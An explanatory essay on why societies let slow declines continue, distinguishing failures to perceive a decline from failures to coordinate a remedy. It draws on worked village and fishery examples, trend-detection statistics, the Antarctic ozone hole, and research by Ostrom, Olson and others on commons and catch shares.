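# Failure to perceive and failure to coordinate in slow societal decline

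## What is the difference between a decline nobody sees and one nobody stops?

Slow societal decline is the gradual loss, over years or generations, of something a society depends on, such as its soil, its water, its fish stocks or the competence of its government. Archaeologists, economists and organisational researchers have long asked why societies let such losses continue. Two common answers are that the people who could have changed course did not know anything was wrong, or that they knew but failed to act together.

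In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter questioned the many accounts that blame ancient collapses on a failing resource, such as exhausted fields, felled forests or salt in the irrigation water. He found them incomplete because they implied that a society watched itself weaken and did nothing. Complex societies have central decision-making, channels for information and the means to move labour and supplies to where there is a shortage. Coping with a bad environment, he wrote, may be "one of the things that complex societies do best". He found it curious that they would collapse under conditions their institutions equip them to handle.

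Tainter concluded that a depleted resource explains little until someone identifies what in the society's structure, politics, beliefs or economy blocked a response. The geographer Jared Diamond (2003), in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, took him, a little unfairly, to be ruling out environmental mismanagement altogether, and replied that societies plainly do make such mistakes. Diamond's lecture is in effect an attempt to identify what blocks a response.

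Diamond arranged the failures of group decisions in a rough sequence of four. A group may fail to anticipate a problem, as when Norse settlers in Iceland treated its light volcanic soils like the heavy clays of Norway and lost half the topsoil to the sea. It may fail to perceive the problem once it has arrived. It may perceive the problem but not try to solve it, which Diamond thought was perhaps the most common failure and the most surprising. Or it may try and not succeed. The distinction between a decline nobody sees and one nobody stops comes from the step between perceiving and trying. In *Slow Response of Societies to New Problems*, Marten Scheffer, Westley and Brock similarly distinguish late detection from late regulation as sources of delay in dealing with problems that a small part of society causes and the whole of society suffers from.

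### Who has to see what

A society fails to perceive a decline when the people whose decisions matter do not notice it, or do not recognise it as a decline, while they could still correct it. A society fails to coordinate when enough people see the decline, but their separate incentives or conflicting interests prevent an effective joint response.

Both definitions depend on whose perception counts. Someone notices almost every decline, so a failure to perceive would hardly ever happen if one informed person were enough for a decline to count as perceived. If every citizen had to know, nearly every failure would qualify. MDWiki's *Predictable surprise* describes a borderline category from Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins. A predictable surprise is a problem that at least some people know about, that is getting worse and will probably end in a crisis, and that key decision-makers either don't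 prioritize or respond to too slowly. If the experts' knowledge never reached the decision-makers, the failure was one of perception. If it reached them and they set it aside because acting would have hurt them or their supporters in the near term, the failure was one of coordination.

Who the decision-makers are depends on the remedy. An official who can close a well alone has to know about the decline. If the remedy requires a vote, a tax or a change of habits, the public is a decision-maker too and also has to know about it.

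People may miss the trend itself, or see it but mistake its cause, as when they blame a falling water level on a dry summer. They may also know the cause but underestimate the seriousness, expecting the water to last a century when it will last a decade. All of these count here as failures to perceive, because any of them can keep people from trying a remedy. What Diamond calls failure to anticipate counts too, since a slow decline seldom arrives at a clear moment that would separate foreseeing it from noticing it.

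Game theorists often use "coordination" narrowly, for problems in which the parties want compatible outcomes and only have to settle on the same one, like drivers choosing a side of the road. Once the others have chosen, nobody gains by differing. The broader sense used here also covers situations in which each party gains by continuing as before, no matter what the others do (a commons dilemma), and situations in which some people profit from the decline and would lose if it were stopped.

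"Failure to coordinate" describes that last group badly, since it suggests a misunderstanding that people could resolve by talking. Diamond recounts that until 1971, mining companies in Montana dumped toxic waste into rivers because no state law made them clean up. After the state passed one, companies found that they could extract the ore and declare bankruptcy before paying for the clean-up. Diamond writes that they had "correctly perceived" where their interests lay. Because the problem was a conflict of interest, a report on river pollution would have given the companies no information they needed.

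### Two tests and a village well

Diamond also observed that groups fail in many of the ways individuals do, but that groups can also fail because their members' interests conflict. This suggests that the two failures could be told apart by changing only what people know, then changing only their interests.

The information test is whether accurate information would have led to a remedy if incentives had stayed the same. It assumes that the people whose decisions matter receive the information and believe it. The single-owner test is whether one decision-maker who bore all the costs and benefits, and had the same information that people actually had, would have applied a remedy. This second test has a precedent in law and economics. The legal scholar Richard Epstein proposed that courts settle property conflicts by asking how a single owner of all the resources would use them to get the most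 value (Danzon 1993, *Comment on Epstein, "Holdouts, Externalities, and the Single Owner"*).

An invented village shows how the tests work. Twenty households share a well, and each can water its garden once or twice a day. A household's second watering grows vegetables worth 50 coins a year, but it also draws down the water, causing C coins of damage a year, split equally among all twenty households. A household that knows C and looks after its own interests stops only when its share, C/20, exceeds 50, so C must be above 1,000. A single owner of the well and all the gardens would bear all the damage, so he would stop as soon as he believed C exceeded 50. When C is between 50 and 1,000, the second watering does the village more harm than good but still benefits the household.

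| C as the villagers believe it | True C | Would households stop if they knew the true C? | Would a single owner stop on the believed C? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | Yes | No | Perception failed |
| 100 | 100 | No | Yes | Coordination failed |
| 100 | 1,200 | Yes | Yes | Either remedy would have sufficed |
| 0 | 100 | No | No | Both remedies were necessary |
| 30 | 30 | No | No | The village accepted the decline |

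The villagers may believe the damage is 0 when it is really 1,200, perhaps because the variation between wet and dry years has hidden the fall in the water level. Each household then gains 50 coins from its own second watering but loses 60, so telling the villagers about the damage is enough to make them stop. Handing the well to a single owner who is equally ignorant would change nothing, because he would go on watering.

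When every household knows that a second watering does 100 coins of damage, each still waters twice, because it gains 50 coins of vegetables and bears only 5 coins of the damage it causes. All twenty do the same, so each suffers 100 coins of damage and ends up 50 coins worse off than if all had held back. A more precise gauge in the well would not help, because they already know the damage, but a single owner would bear the full 100 and stop at once.

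The answer to both tests is yes when the villagers know about the damage but badly underestimate it. Each household would stop for its own sake if it knew the true figure, and a single owner would stop even if he believed the villagers' estimate. Historians who disagree about whether ignorance or self-interest ruined such a place may both be right, because removing either would have saved it.

Two negative answers are harder to interpret. Ignorance and divided interests may each be enough to keep the decline going, in which case the village needs both the true figure and a new arrangement. People may also accept the decline, or be unable to stop it, as when a long drought empties the well whatever anyone does to the gardens. These possibilities can be distinguished by asking whether a single owner with accurate information would have acted. He would if the true damage were 100, but not if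 it were 30, because the vegetables would then be worth more than the water.

Accepting a decline can make sense for a resource's owner. Cropper's *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* sets out conditions under which a sole owner does best by harvesting a living stock to extinction. In one case, the owner discounts future income at a higher rate than the species can grow and starts from a small enough stock. People may also accept a decline out of desperation. Diamond describes poor fishermen who dynamite tropical reefs to feed their children today, knowing that they are destroying their livelihood.

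In the information test, "incentives unchanged" means that any existing institutions also stay the same. The village in the table has none. If it had a council that could ration water by majority vote and padlock the winch, learning that the damage is 100 would lead to a remedy, because general restraint saves every household 50 coins a year. Whether the same measurement helps a village can therefore depend on its institutions.

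The imaginary owner must also look far enough ahead and have a definite set of preferences. According to NAAFE's *Tribute to Anthony Scott* (2005), the economist showed in 1955 that a sole owner who cares only about the current season will fish just as an open-access fleet does. His fishing differs from the fleet's when he counts the effect of this year's catch on later ones. As for preferences, Danzon objects that the device leaves open whose the owner should have. If half the village prizes its gardens and the other half wants only drinking water, adding everything up in money assumes an answer to their dispute. The test is most reliable where people broadly agree on what they are losing.

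People can mismanage a resource even when they have sole ownership of it. *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* reports an experiment in which 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, each had exclusive rights to their own copy of the same simulated fish stock. They built on average 60 per cent more capacity than they needed and drove the stock 15 per cent below its best level. A commons dilemma cannot explain this, because nobody shared the stock, and the paper attributes it to a misreading of how the stock responds to fishing. A 15 per cent shortfall in a simulation is much less severe than the ruin of a real fishery, but the result is a reason not to infer a coordination failure merely because many people overused a shared resource.

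Knowledge and interest are not always separable. Bazerman told the Harvard Gazette (*Missed opportunities*, 2014) that people who half-see a problem are busy and do not expect bad news to make them happier, so they do not find out more. Asked whether such a person failed to notice or noticed and failed to act, he thought the answer was "often somewhere in the middle". The tests still leave room for that middle, but they require anyone who assigns a case to one side to say what would have changed the outcome. Records of what people knew and comparisons with places that managed better can support or undermine that claim.

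### When people see, agree and still cannot act

Both definitions assume that a remedy is still possible, which isn't always true. In a loss of capacity to act, people see the decline and would act together, but no longer have the means to change its course. According to one reading of Tainter, published by Econlib (2010), this loss is central to his theory. On that reading, complex societies grow into interlocking systems that nobody can simplify, so they can't scale back under stress even if they want to.

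Diamond's fourth stage, trying without success, overlaps with loss of capacity but is wider. His example in his Edge lecture is leafy spurge, a Montana weed that has roots 20 feet deep and resists every affordable treatment. Montana never had the means to remove it, whereas in a loss of capacity people lose means they once had. Thirty years on, every household in the village may read the mark on the well wall and vote to dig deeper, and then find that the last people who knew how to dig have moved away and there is no money to hire others.

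At that date, the answer to both tests is no, and the case looks beyond remedy. At year five, the same tests might have clearly shown a failure to coordinate. A diagnosis therefore needs a date, and the useful one is the last date when a remedy was still available. Because an unnoticed decline and an unchecked one can both end in lost capacity, it is easy to mistake the final inability to act for the original cause.

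Distinguishing these failures is useful because they need different remedies. When people fail to perceive a decline, the remedy is measurement, which requires gauges, surveys, long records and someone whose job is to read them. A failure to coordinate requires changing incentives through rules, prices, property rights or compensation for those who would lose from the remedy. Choosing the wrong remedy wastes money and lets the decline continue while everyone waits for results.

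In 1919, two government biologists wrote that an Alaskan cannery owner who saw the danger and spared some fish would merely leave them to his competitors (reprinted in Karpoff 2021, *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*). They added that secure fishing rights would give the canners a reason to cooperate. By their reasoning, education alone would not help.

People who blame incentives can still disagree about the remedy. Karpoff contrasts Garrett Hardin, whose 1968 essay made the commons dilemma famous, with economists who had analysed it earlier. Hardin blamed individual freedom in a world of fixed limits and called for coercion, while the economists blamed the lack of exclusive rights and favoured assigning them. Neither a gauge nor new rights would be enough if the village had lost the capacity to dig. It would have to recover its diggers, or it would have needed to keep some of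 them employed while the well was still full.

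## How can a decline go unregistered?

A decline can go unregistered even in a society that has the will and the institutions to stop it. Diamond placed failure to perceive second in his sequence of four failures and gave three causes for it. Human senses may be unable to detect the change. The people who manage the resource may be too far away to notice the change. Or wide swings from year to year may hide a slow trend.

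### Invisible changes and distant managers

Diamond uses soil fertility as an example of something people cannot perceive directly. The nutrients that make soil fertile are invisible, and chemists learned to measure them only in modern times. In Australia, on the Pacific island of Mangareva and in parts of the US Southwest, rain had already washed most of these nutrients out of the ground. A farmer in such a place can see that the harvest is poor, but without a chemical test he can easily blame the seed or the weather and try the wrong remedy.

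Distance is a less clear-cut cause. In notes on Diamond's book *Collapse*, Grossi summarises the example of the largest logging company in Montana, which is based in Seattle and can ignore the invasive weeds on its land. Grossi adds that distant managers may neither know nor care about a problem, but these are different failures. Ignorance would explain the company's inaction if its managers would pay for weed control once they received a survey of the land, but not if they would ignore the survey because neighbouring ranchers bear most of the damage.

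### How long can yearly variation hide a trend?

A fish population might fall by 1 per cent a year while weather and sampling error push each yearly count up or down by about 20 per cent. Chance would then change the count from one year to the next far more than the decline would, so a single low or high count would be poor evidence of whether the population is declining.

In *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends* (1987), the ecologist Tim Gerrodette showed how to use the number of samples, their variability and the rate of change to estimate the chance of detecting a trend. His method fits a straight line to readings taken at regular intervals, and the calculation can be approximated in a few steps.

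Taking the logarithm of each year's reading turns a steady percentage decline into a straight line. The steepness of that line, b, is 0.01 for a decline of 1 per cent a year. The typical scatter of the readings around the line, s, is 0.2 for scatter of about 20 per cent. After T yearly readings, the uncertainty in the estimate of b (its standard error) is roughly s × √(12/T³). It shrinks quickly as T grows, because each extra year adds a reading and also gives the decline more time to build up.

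Scientists conventionally accept a trend as real if chance alone would produce a slope that steep less than 5 per cent of the time. If they also want an 80 per cent chance of catching a trend that really exists, the true slope has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, and solving for the number of years gives:

T ≈ cube root of (12 × s² × 7.84 / b²)

| Scatter (s) | Yearly decline | Years needed to detect it | Share lost by then |
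|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 21 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 10 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 34 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 16 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 1% | 53 | 41% |
| 0.4 | 3% | 26 | 54% |

With scatter of 0.2, a decline of 1 per cent a year takes about 34 years to detect, by which time 28 per cent is gone. A decline of 3 per cent a year takes about 16 years, by which time 38 per cent is gone. The slower decline goes undetected for longer than most people hold a job or an office. Halving the scatter would make it detectable more than a decade earlier. Extra sampling can achieve that only where the scatter comes from measurement error, because it cannot remove real swings caused by weather.

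These figures assume one reading a year, a steady percentage decline, and scatter that stays the same size and is independent from year to year. They also assume an analyst who knows the size of the scatter beforehand and tests for a trend only once, at the end. In real data, good and bad years often come in runs, and a run of bad years looks like a trend, so detecting a real decline takes longer. Having to estimate the scatter from the same readings adds about a year to the 16-year figure.

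Link and Hatfield objected that Gerrodette's method overstated the chance of detecting a trend. Gerrodette (1991) replied in *Models for Power of Detecting Trends* that their comments did not invalidate his original analysis. White (2019) studied how many years of data it takes to estimate a population's trend, and expected the number to depend strongly on how variable the population is. That matters for fish stocks such as northern cod, where scientists had to rely on error-prone surveys and catch rates.

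The 5 per cent threshold is a choice too. Someone who tested only for declines and accepted a false alarm one time in five would detect the 1 per cent decline after about 24 years instead of 34.

### Forgetting what was normal

People without records from decades ago have to compare the present with what they remember. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes as normal the stocks it knew at the start of its career and measures later losses from there. Stocks are lower by the time the next generation starts work, and it takes that lower level as normal, so one long loss can look like several small ones.

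Researchers distinguish two ways a decline can go unregistered. In generational amnesia, older people remember more abundant times but younger people never learn of them. In personal amnesia, people forget changes they lived through.

Fish populations in Mexico's Gulf of California had fallen steeply over 60 years when researchers surveyed 108 fishers there. Old fishers named five times as many once-plentiful species that had since been depleted as young fishers did, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. Old fishers had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Their longer careers gave them more chances of a record day, but are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Few of the young fishers realised that large species had ever been common.

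A similar difference appears at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil. According to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73 per cent of the older beach-seine fishers there recognised one shark species as overexploited, while beginners believed that it was naturally rare. The beginners were right that the shark was scarce but did not recognise that it had declined.

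Interviews alone cannot establish whether old fishers remember correctly. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) describes research by Papworth and colleagues on what people know about birds, and ends with one researcher's warning that time can warp both individual and collective memory. She thought nothing could replace long-term independent monitoring.

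Britain's long-term bird records make it possible to check people's impressions of change. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* used large online questionnaires about long-term changes in ten UK species. The baseline against which people judged the birds' abundance appeared to shift with each generation, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020). Only a few participants showed personal amnesia, meaning that they judged current numbers well but remembered no change. For the house sparrow and the tree pipit, older participants were more likely both to know about the decline and to support conservation. Older people may care more about these birds for other reasons, so this is weak evidence that forgetting reduces support.

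Professionals may be less prone to shifting baseline syndrome. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a study of environmental managers, found that experience had no significant effect on their views of how abundant species were, had been at their peak or should be. A further analysis indicated that any effect found in a larger sample would be too small to matter much in practice. Managers often make the decisions that count, so the public's forgetting amounts to a societal failure to perceive only where the remedy needs public consent.

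Adults can also lose track of a change within a few years. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. It compared the number of posts about the weather in each county and week with how far the temperature departed from the 1981–1990 norm for that place and season. In cold seasons, unusually cold weeks drew more posts about the weather, but this effect disappeared in counties where such cold had returned for more than five years in a row. People appeared to judge the weather against what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier.

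People might have stopped commenting on unusual temperatures because they had adapted and were no longer bothered. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people were still affected by weather they had stopped remarking on. When the team applied this short memory to projections of a high-emissions future, the United States was cooler than its residents expected in an average of 26 per cent of years this century, even as it warmed greatly.

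People who post less about the heat may still know that summers have changed but have nothing new to say about them. Moore and colleagues also studied only average temperatures, and thought that people might be slower to get used to storms, droughts, wildfires and floods.

How a record presents a change also affects how serious the change looks. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, told 799 people about a fictional town where residents skated on the lake in winter. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends. On a scale of 1 to 10, people who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for people who saw temperatures.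 They also believed that the temperature had risen more than the other group did, although they had seen no temperature data. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, puts the difference in perceived impact at 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.54.

A second experiment, with 398 people, suggested a reason. Of the participants who saw a lake record, 73 per cent thought it showed a sudden change, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures. The researchers had built a constant rate of change into both records. Using a statistical model, Liu and colleagues showed that a gradual rise in temperature can look like ordinary variation, while a cluster of ice-free winters looks like a sudden change in how often the lake freezes. The lake graph therefore alarmed people partly by misleading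 them.

People who saw the temperatures still judged the trend less serious than those who saw the lake record, even when a line drawn through the temperatures made the trend hard to miss. A smaller experiment, in which 247 people saw real lake and temperature records, gave a result in the same direction.

All these studies concern individuals, and a society can know things that most of its members have forgotten. None compares a society that forgot with one that remembered, or estimates how much sooner a remedy would have come if people had known more. Moore and colleagues found that recent local temperatures were related to how many people in a county believed in climate change, but they presented this as an initial result and did not measure effects on policy. Organisations with instruments and archives can also miss a decline, as happened with the ozone layer.

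### The Antarctic ozone hole

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs harmful ultraviolet light from the sun. By the early 1980s scientists expected chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that release chlorine, to thin this layer. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall a predicted global average loss of about 1 per cent a decade. By the formula above, detecting so small a trend within ten years would require yearly readings that scattered by no more than about a third of one per cent, and few people expected to see any thinning soon.

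In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a far larger loss above their station at Halley. Springtime ozone there had fallen steeply, and in October 1983 it dropped below 200 Dobson units for the first time, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 2 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978, so many people asked why NASA had not reported the loss first.

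Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, called it a myth that NASA's computer threw away the low readings, which is the usual explanation for why the Antarctic ozone hole went unnoticed. He said the story began when a colleague gave a mistaken answer in a television interview. McPeters was replying to the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim, who had tried to trace the story and eventually wrote to NASA (*Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, 1990). The story appears in a Lawrence Hall of Science teaching text, *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, where students learn that researchers had instructed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

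According to McPeters, the software kept every reading but flagged values below 180 units as possible errors, because nobody had reliably measured ozone that low before 1983. When his team processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984, the number of flags jumped. The team suspected a faulty instrument and checked the satellite against the only ground readings it had, from the South Pole. Those showed a normal 300 units where the satellite showed fewer than 180. But the ground readings were wrong, because the operators had used the wrong wavelengths.

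In October 1984, new data from the South Pole agreed with the satellite's, and in December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference the following August. Bhartia and McPeters belonged to the team they are defending, but the summary predates the British paper by five months and supports their account. Farman was more critical of NASA. A reader's comment beneath Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017) quotes an interview in which he said that NASA had flagged about 70 per cent of the October readings while "no-one was looking at it". But he also said that NASA knew by about January 1985, before his own paper appeared.

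Poor communication added to the delay. In October 1983, Shanklin wrote to ask NASA whether its satellite could confirm readings of around 200 units. His letter went to a centre in Virginia that did not manage the satellite's ozone instruments, and there is no record that anyone forwarded it to the Maryland centre that did. The Maryland team could not have answered him yet anyway, because its data processing was about nine months behind. The British had not sent the Halley readings to the international archive where NASA looked for ground data. In 1984, a Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, reported low ozone over another Antarctic station, but his report attracted little attention.

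Gavin Schmidt concludes that the isolation of research groups delayed the discovery of the ozone hole more than blind trust in software did. He thinks that NASA, the Japanese or the South Pole group would soon have found the hole if Farman had not. The flags and the misdirected letter therefore delayed the discovery by months, not decades. An earlier and more basic failure of perception was that scientists expected a slight thinning of ozone worldwide and did not foresee a deep seasonal loss over Antarctica.

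In 1987, two years after the British paper, governments agreed to restrict CFCs by signing the Montreal Protocol. The information test requires a remedy to follow accurate information when perception has failed, and this case fits only roughly. Bhartia and McPeters point out that plans to phase out the gases existed before anyone had found the hole, and that the discovery arguably had no direct influence on the signing, though they credit it with persuading the public and policymakers to accept the restrictions. In late 1985, scientists could still plausibly blame the loss on air currents or the solar cycle. The decisive evidence that chlorine was responsible came from aircraft measurements in 1987, the year of the treaty. Better information probably mattered, but governments had already begun to act when it arrived.

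Substitutes may also have made agreement easier. In the village with the well, households that knew the damage was 100 coins went on watering twice because each bore only 5 of it. If a rain barrel let each household grow almost the same vegetables, so that the second watering was worth only 3 coins more, each would stop for its own sake, without any agreement. A manufacturer that can switch cheaply to another chemical also has less reason to resist a ban.

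Replacing CFCs cost money. Bhartia and McPeters describe gases with broad benefits to society and a chemical industry worth billions of dollars, and in 1987 manufacturers were still developing replacements for many uses. But the prospect of substitutes gave governments a way to protect the ozone layer without giving up refrigeration. Fishers who learn that their stock is shrinking may have no other catch to turn to, so equally good information could leave their incentive to keep fishing almost unchanged.

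## Why would people keep contributing to a decline they can see?

In the summer of 1951, the Canadian economist Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island. The number of fishers and traps had grown substantially, but landings had not risen in years, and the fishers were poor. They could see from their own earnings that the fishing was bad. Gordon wanted to know why so many people kept fishing.

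His explanation was that a newcomer considers what the average boat earns, not how much one more boat adds to the total catch. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) set this out in general form. Suppose a boat costs 50 coins a day to run, and ten boats each land fish worth 80 coins a day. Each further boat lowers the value of every boat's landings by 5 coins. An eleventh boat would land fish worth 75 coins, more than it costs to run, so it joins. But the fleet's total landings rise by only 25 coins, from 800 to 825, which is half the new boat's running cost.

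Boats keep joining until there are sixteen, each landing 50 and making no profit. Together they catch even less than thirteen boats would. If there were only eight, each would land 90 and make a profit of 40. Gordon argued that most of what people call overexploitation is the loss of this profit, which economists call rent, and that the profit is lost because nobody owns the fish.

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, made the same argument with a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps everything it earns, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. As Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out, William Lloyd had made this point in lectures in the 1830s, and Hardin did not mention Gordon. Hardin added that such a pasture may work well for centuries, as long as war, poaching and disease keep people and cattle below the number the land can support.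 A long history of harmless use is therefore poor evidence that a commons is safe.

### What would make one user stop?

Ten people share a resource, and each can take one extra unit of it. Each extra unit is worth 10 to the person who takes it and causes 20 in damage, split equally among all ten. The taker bears 2 of the damage and so gains 8, while the group as a whole loses 10.

| How many of the other nine take a unit | Your result if you hold back | Your result if you take one |
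|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +8 |
| Five | −10 | −2 |
| All nine | −18 | −10 |

Taking a unit leaves a person 8 better off in every row, so nobody has to guess what the others will do. When all ten take one, each ends up 10 worse off than if all had taken none.

As in the village with the well, better information changes nothing unless it reveals much greater damage, here more than 100 per unit.

An expected fine above 8 does stop them. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if inspectors catch one taker in ten, the fine itself must be more than 80. Every user has a reason to vote for a fine that works, since it moves each of them from −10 to 0, minus the cost of enforcement. A person can sensibly support a fine for something he would do if there were no fine. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited* quotes Hardin's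 phrase for this, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

But enforcement can itself become a commons dilemma, because somebody has to pay the inspectors and each user would prefer that the others did.

The example also assumes that people care only about their own payoff. In laboratory versions of such games, people typically start by contributing about half their money to the common pot, then contribute less as the rounds go on. Many of them will cooperate if they trust the others to do the same, which makes the dilemma closer to an assurance problem.

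### Why do large groups organise worst?

An expected fine of 10 would stop the taker even in a much larger group. If a thousand people shared the 20 of damage, he would bear 0.02 of it and come out 9.98 ahead, which is still less than the fine. But in a large group it is harder to get anyone to do the work of setting up the fine.

Olson (1965) built a theory on this difficulty in *The Logic of Collective Action*. He claimed that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless the group is quite small or something such as coercion makes them do so. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom writes that the claim soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

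Suppose a campaign costing 1,000 would win a ban on pollution that does 20,000 of damage. If the pollution has ten victims, each loses 2,000, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. If it has 10,000 victims, each loses 2, and none of them will pay. Now suppose the ban would cost five factories 3,000 each. Each factory has enough at stake to pay for a 1,000 campaign against the ban. The factories therefore hire a lobbyist and the 10,000 victims don't, even though the factories stand to lose only 15,000 in total and the victims lose 20,000.

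According to Econlib, Olson argued that the organisers of collective action must give people some incentive to help pay for it, not that collective action would fail. A farmers' association, for instance, can sell its members cheap insurance and spend part of the dues on lobbying. Small groups have trouble too, because the member with the most at stake may pay for nearly everything while the rest contribute little.

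Later writers have questioned how well Olson's theory fits the record. Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) describes how Gunnar Trumbull's book *Strength in Numbers*, on the political power of weak interests, led the Brookings scholar Jonathan Rauch to consider whether Olson was wrong or history had weakened his argument. The ozone treaty also fits the theory poorly. Almost everyone had a small stake in protecting the ozone layer and a few manufacturers had a large stake in the gases that damaged it, yet governments restricted the gases. Organisers can sometimes overcome the obstacle Olson identified.

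### Users who govern their own commons

Many real commons have members and rules, unlike Hardin's pasture. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop argued in 1975 that economists had misunderstood common property by treating it as something anyone could use without limit, when institutions based on it had managed resources usefully since prehistory. A village that owns a pasture jointly can keep outsiders off it and limit how much its own members graze.

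Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) collected cases of this kind. The encyclopedia entry *Tragedy of the commons* credits the book with showing how local communities used shared resources prudently without regulation from above, and links it to her 2009 Nobel Prize in economics.

One of her cases was Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. The villagers owned their grain fields, gardens and hay meadows privately, but grazed their cattle each summer on alpine pasture they held in common. In 1483 they formed an association to regulate the pasture, the forests and the waste land. An outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to the common pasture.

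A rule written down in 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows up the mountain than they could feed through the winter. Winter feed came from each family's own hay meadows, so the rule tied a family's use of the pasture to land that it could not easily expand and that its neighbours could see. A local official fined anyone who sent too many cows and kept half of each fine, which paid for enforcement without requiring every villager to contribute. The rule was still in force when Netting studied the village in the twentieth century.

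Ostrom compared long-lasting arrangements with ones that had failed or were fragile, and listed eight features that the lasting ones tended to share:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and users' duties are in proportion to what they get.
- Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
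- A first offence brings a light penalty, and repeated offences bring heavier ones.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government respects the users' right to make their own rules.
- Where the resource is large, local bodies belong to wider ones.

Several of these features change the calculation in the ten-user example. Monitoring raises the chance of getting caught, and rules that users helped to write may reduce the number who want to cheat. Even a modest first penalty can deter cheating, because the offender learns that others are watching and everybody else learns that cheats are punished.

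These cases refute the claim that a visible decline in a shared resource is inevitable, but they don't show that success is likely everywhere. Ostrom chose resources within a single country, with between 50 and 15,000 users who depended heavily on them. She was not yet willing to call her eight features necessary conditions. Communities that have managed a resource for centuries have had time to abandon rules that didn't work. A fleet with ten years to save a fish stock may not find good rules in time, and fleets from several countries may have no common body to adopt them.

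### Do catch shares prevent fisheries from collapsing?

Governments have also tried individual transferable quotas for fisheries, a remedy closer to the one Gordon's analysis suggested. Scientists recommend a limit on the total catch, the government sets one, and each fisher owns a percentage of it that he can sell. Fishers no longer have to race each other for the fish, and they have a reason to care about the stock's future because their percentages are worth more when it is healthy.

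A fisher with a tenth of the quota still bears only a tenth of the damage if he cheats, so it takes an enforced limit to stop him from taking an extra unit. His share does change the limit he wants. Fishers without secure rights may press the government for a high limit now because they can't count on benefiting later from a lower one.

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) tested whether catch-share quotas prevent collapse, using catch records from 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. By the end of that period, 121 of them had adopted the quotas. The paper counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 per cent of its previous maximum. By 2003, about 27 per cent of the world's fisheries met that definition. The proportion among fisheries with quotas was about half that among the others.

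The team first estimated that adopting quotas lowered the probability of collapse by 13.7 percentage points. But quotas were far more common in places such as Iceland, New Zealand and Alaska than in the rest of the world, and fisheries there might have done better anyway. The team therefore compared quota fisheries with others in the same ecosystems or with similar species, and each fishery with its own past. In the matched comparisons, each year under quotas lowered the probability of collapse by roughly half a percentage point, about enough to cancel the upward trend in other fisheries. The team projected that if quotas had had this effect in every fishery from 1970 onwards, only 9 per cent would have collapsed by 2003.

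Other economists doubted that quotas alone explained the results. In *Do Property Rights Lead to Sustainable Catch Increases?*, Nowlis and van Benthem (2012) objected that the comparison group included fisheries with no catch limit, so quota fisheries might have done better because they had a limit, whether or not anyone owned a share of it. They also examined a related finding that catches were cut by only about 20 per cent when quotas began, then tripled over the next two decades. In standard fishery models, a cut that small could not normally produce such a large recovery. They thought a plausible explanation was better catch reporting, which governments often introduce along with quotas. If so, part of the apparent recovery was fish that people had already been catching but not recording.

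The effect of quotas is also hard to measure because governments may adopt them when a fishery is healthy and there are profits to divide, or when it is in an emergency. Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, found that fisheries that later adopted property rights had already been on a different path from the others. They adjusted for conditions that changed over time, and used countries' adoption of quotas in other areas, such as water or pollution, to separate a general preference for this kind of policy from the state of the fish. They still found that property rights reduced the probability of collapse by around 7 to 8 per cent, but the benefit took about a decade to appear. It was larger where quotas were tradable and where a country protected ownership strongly.

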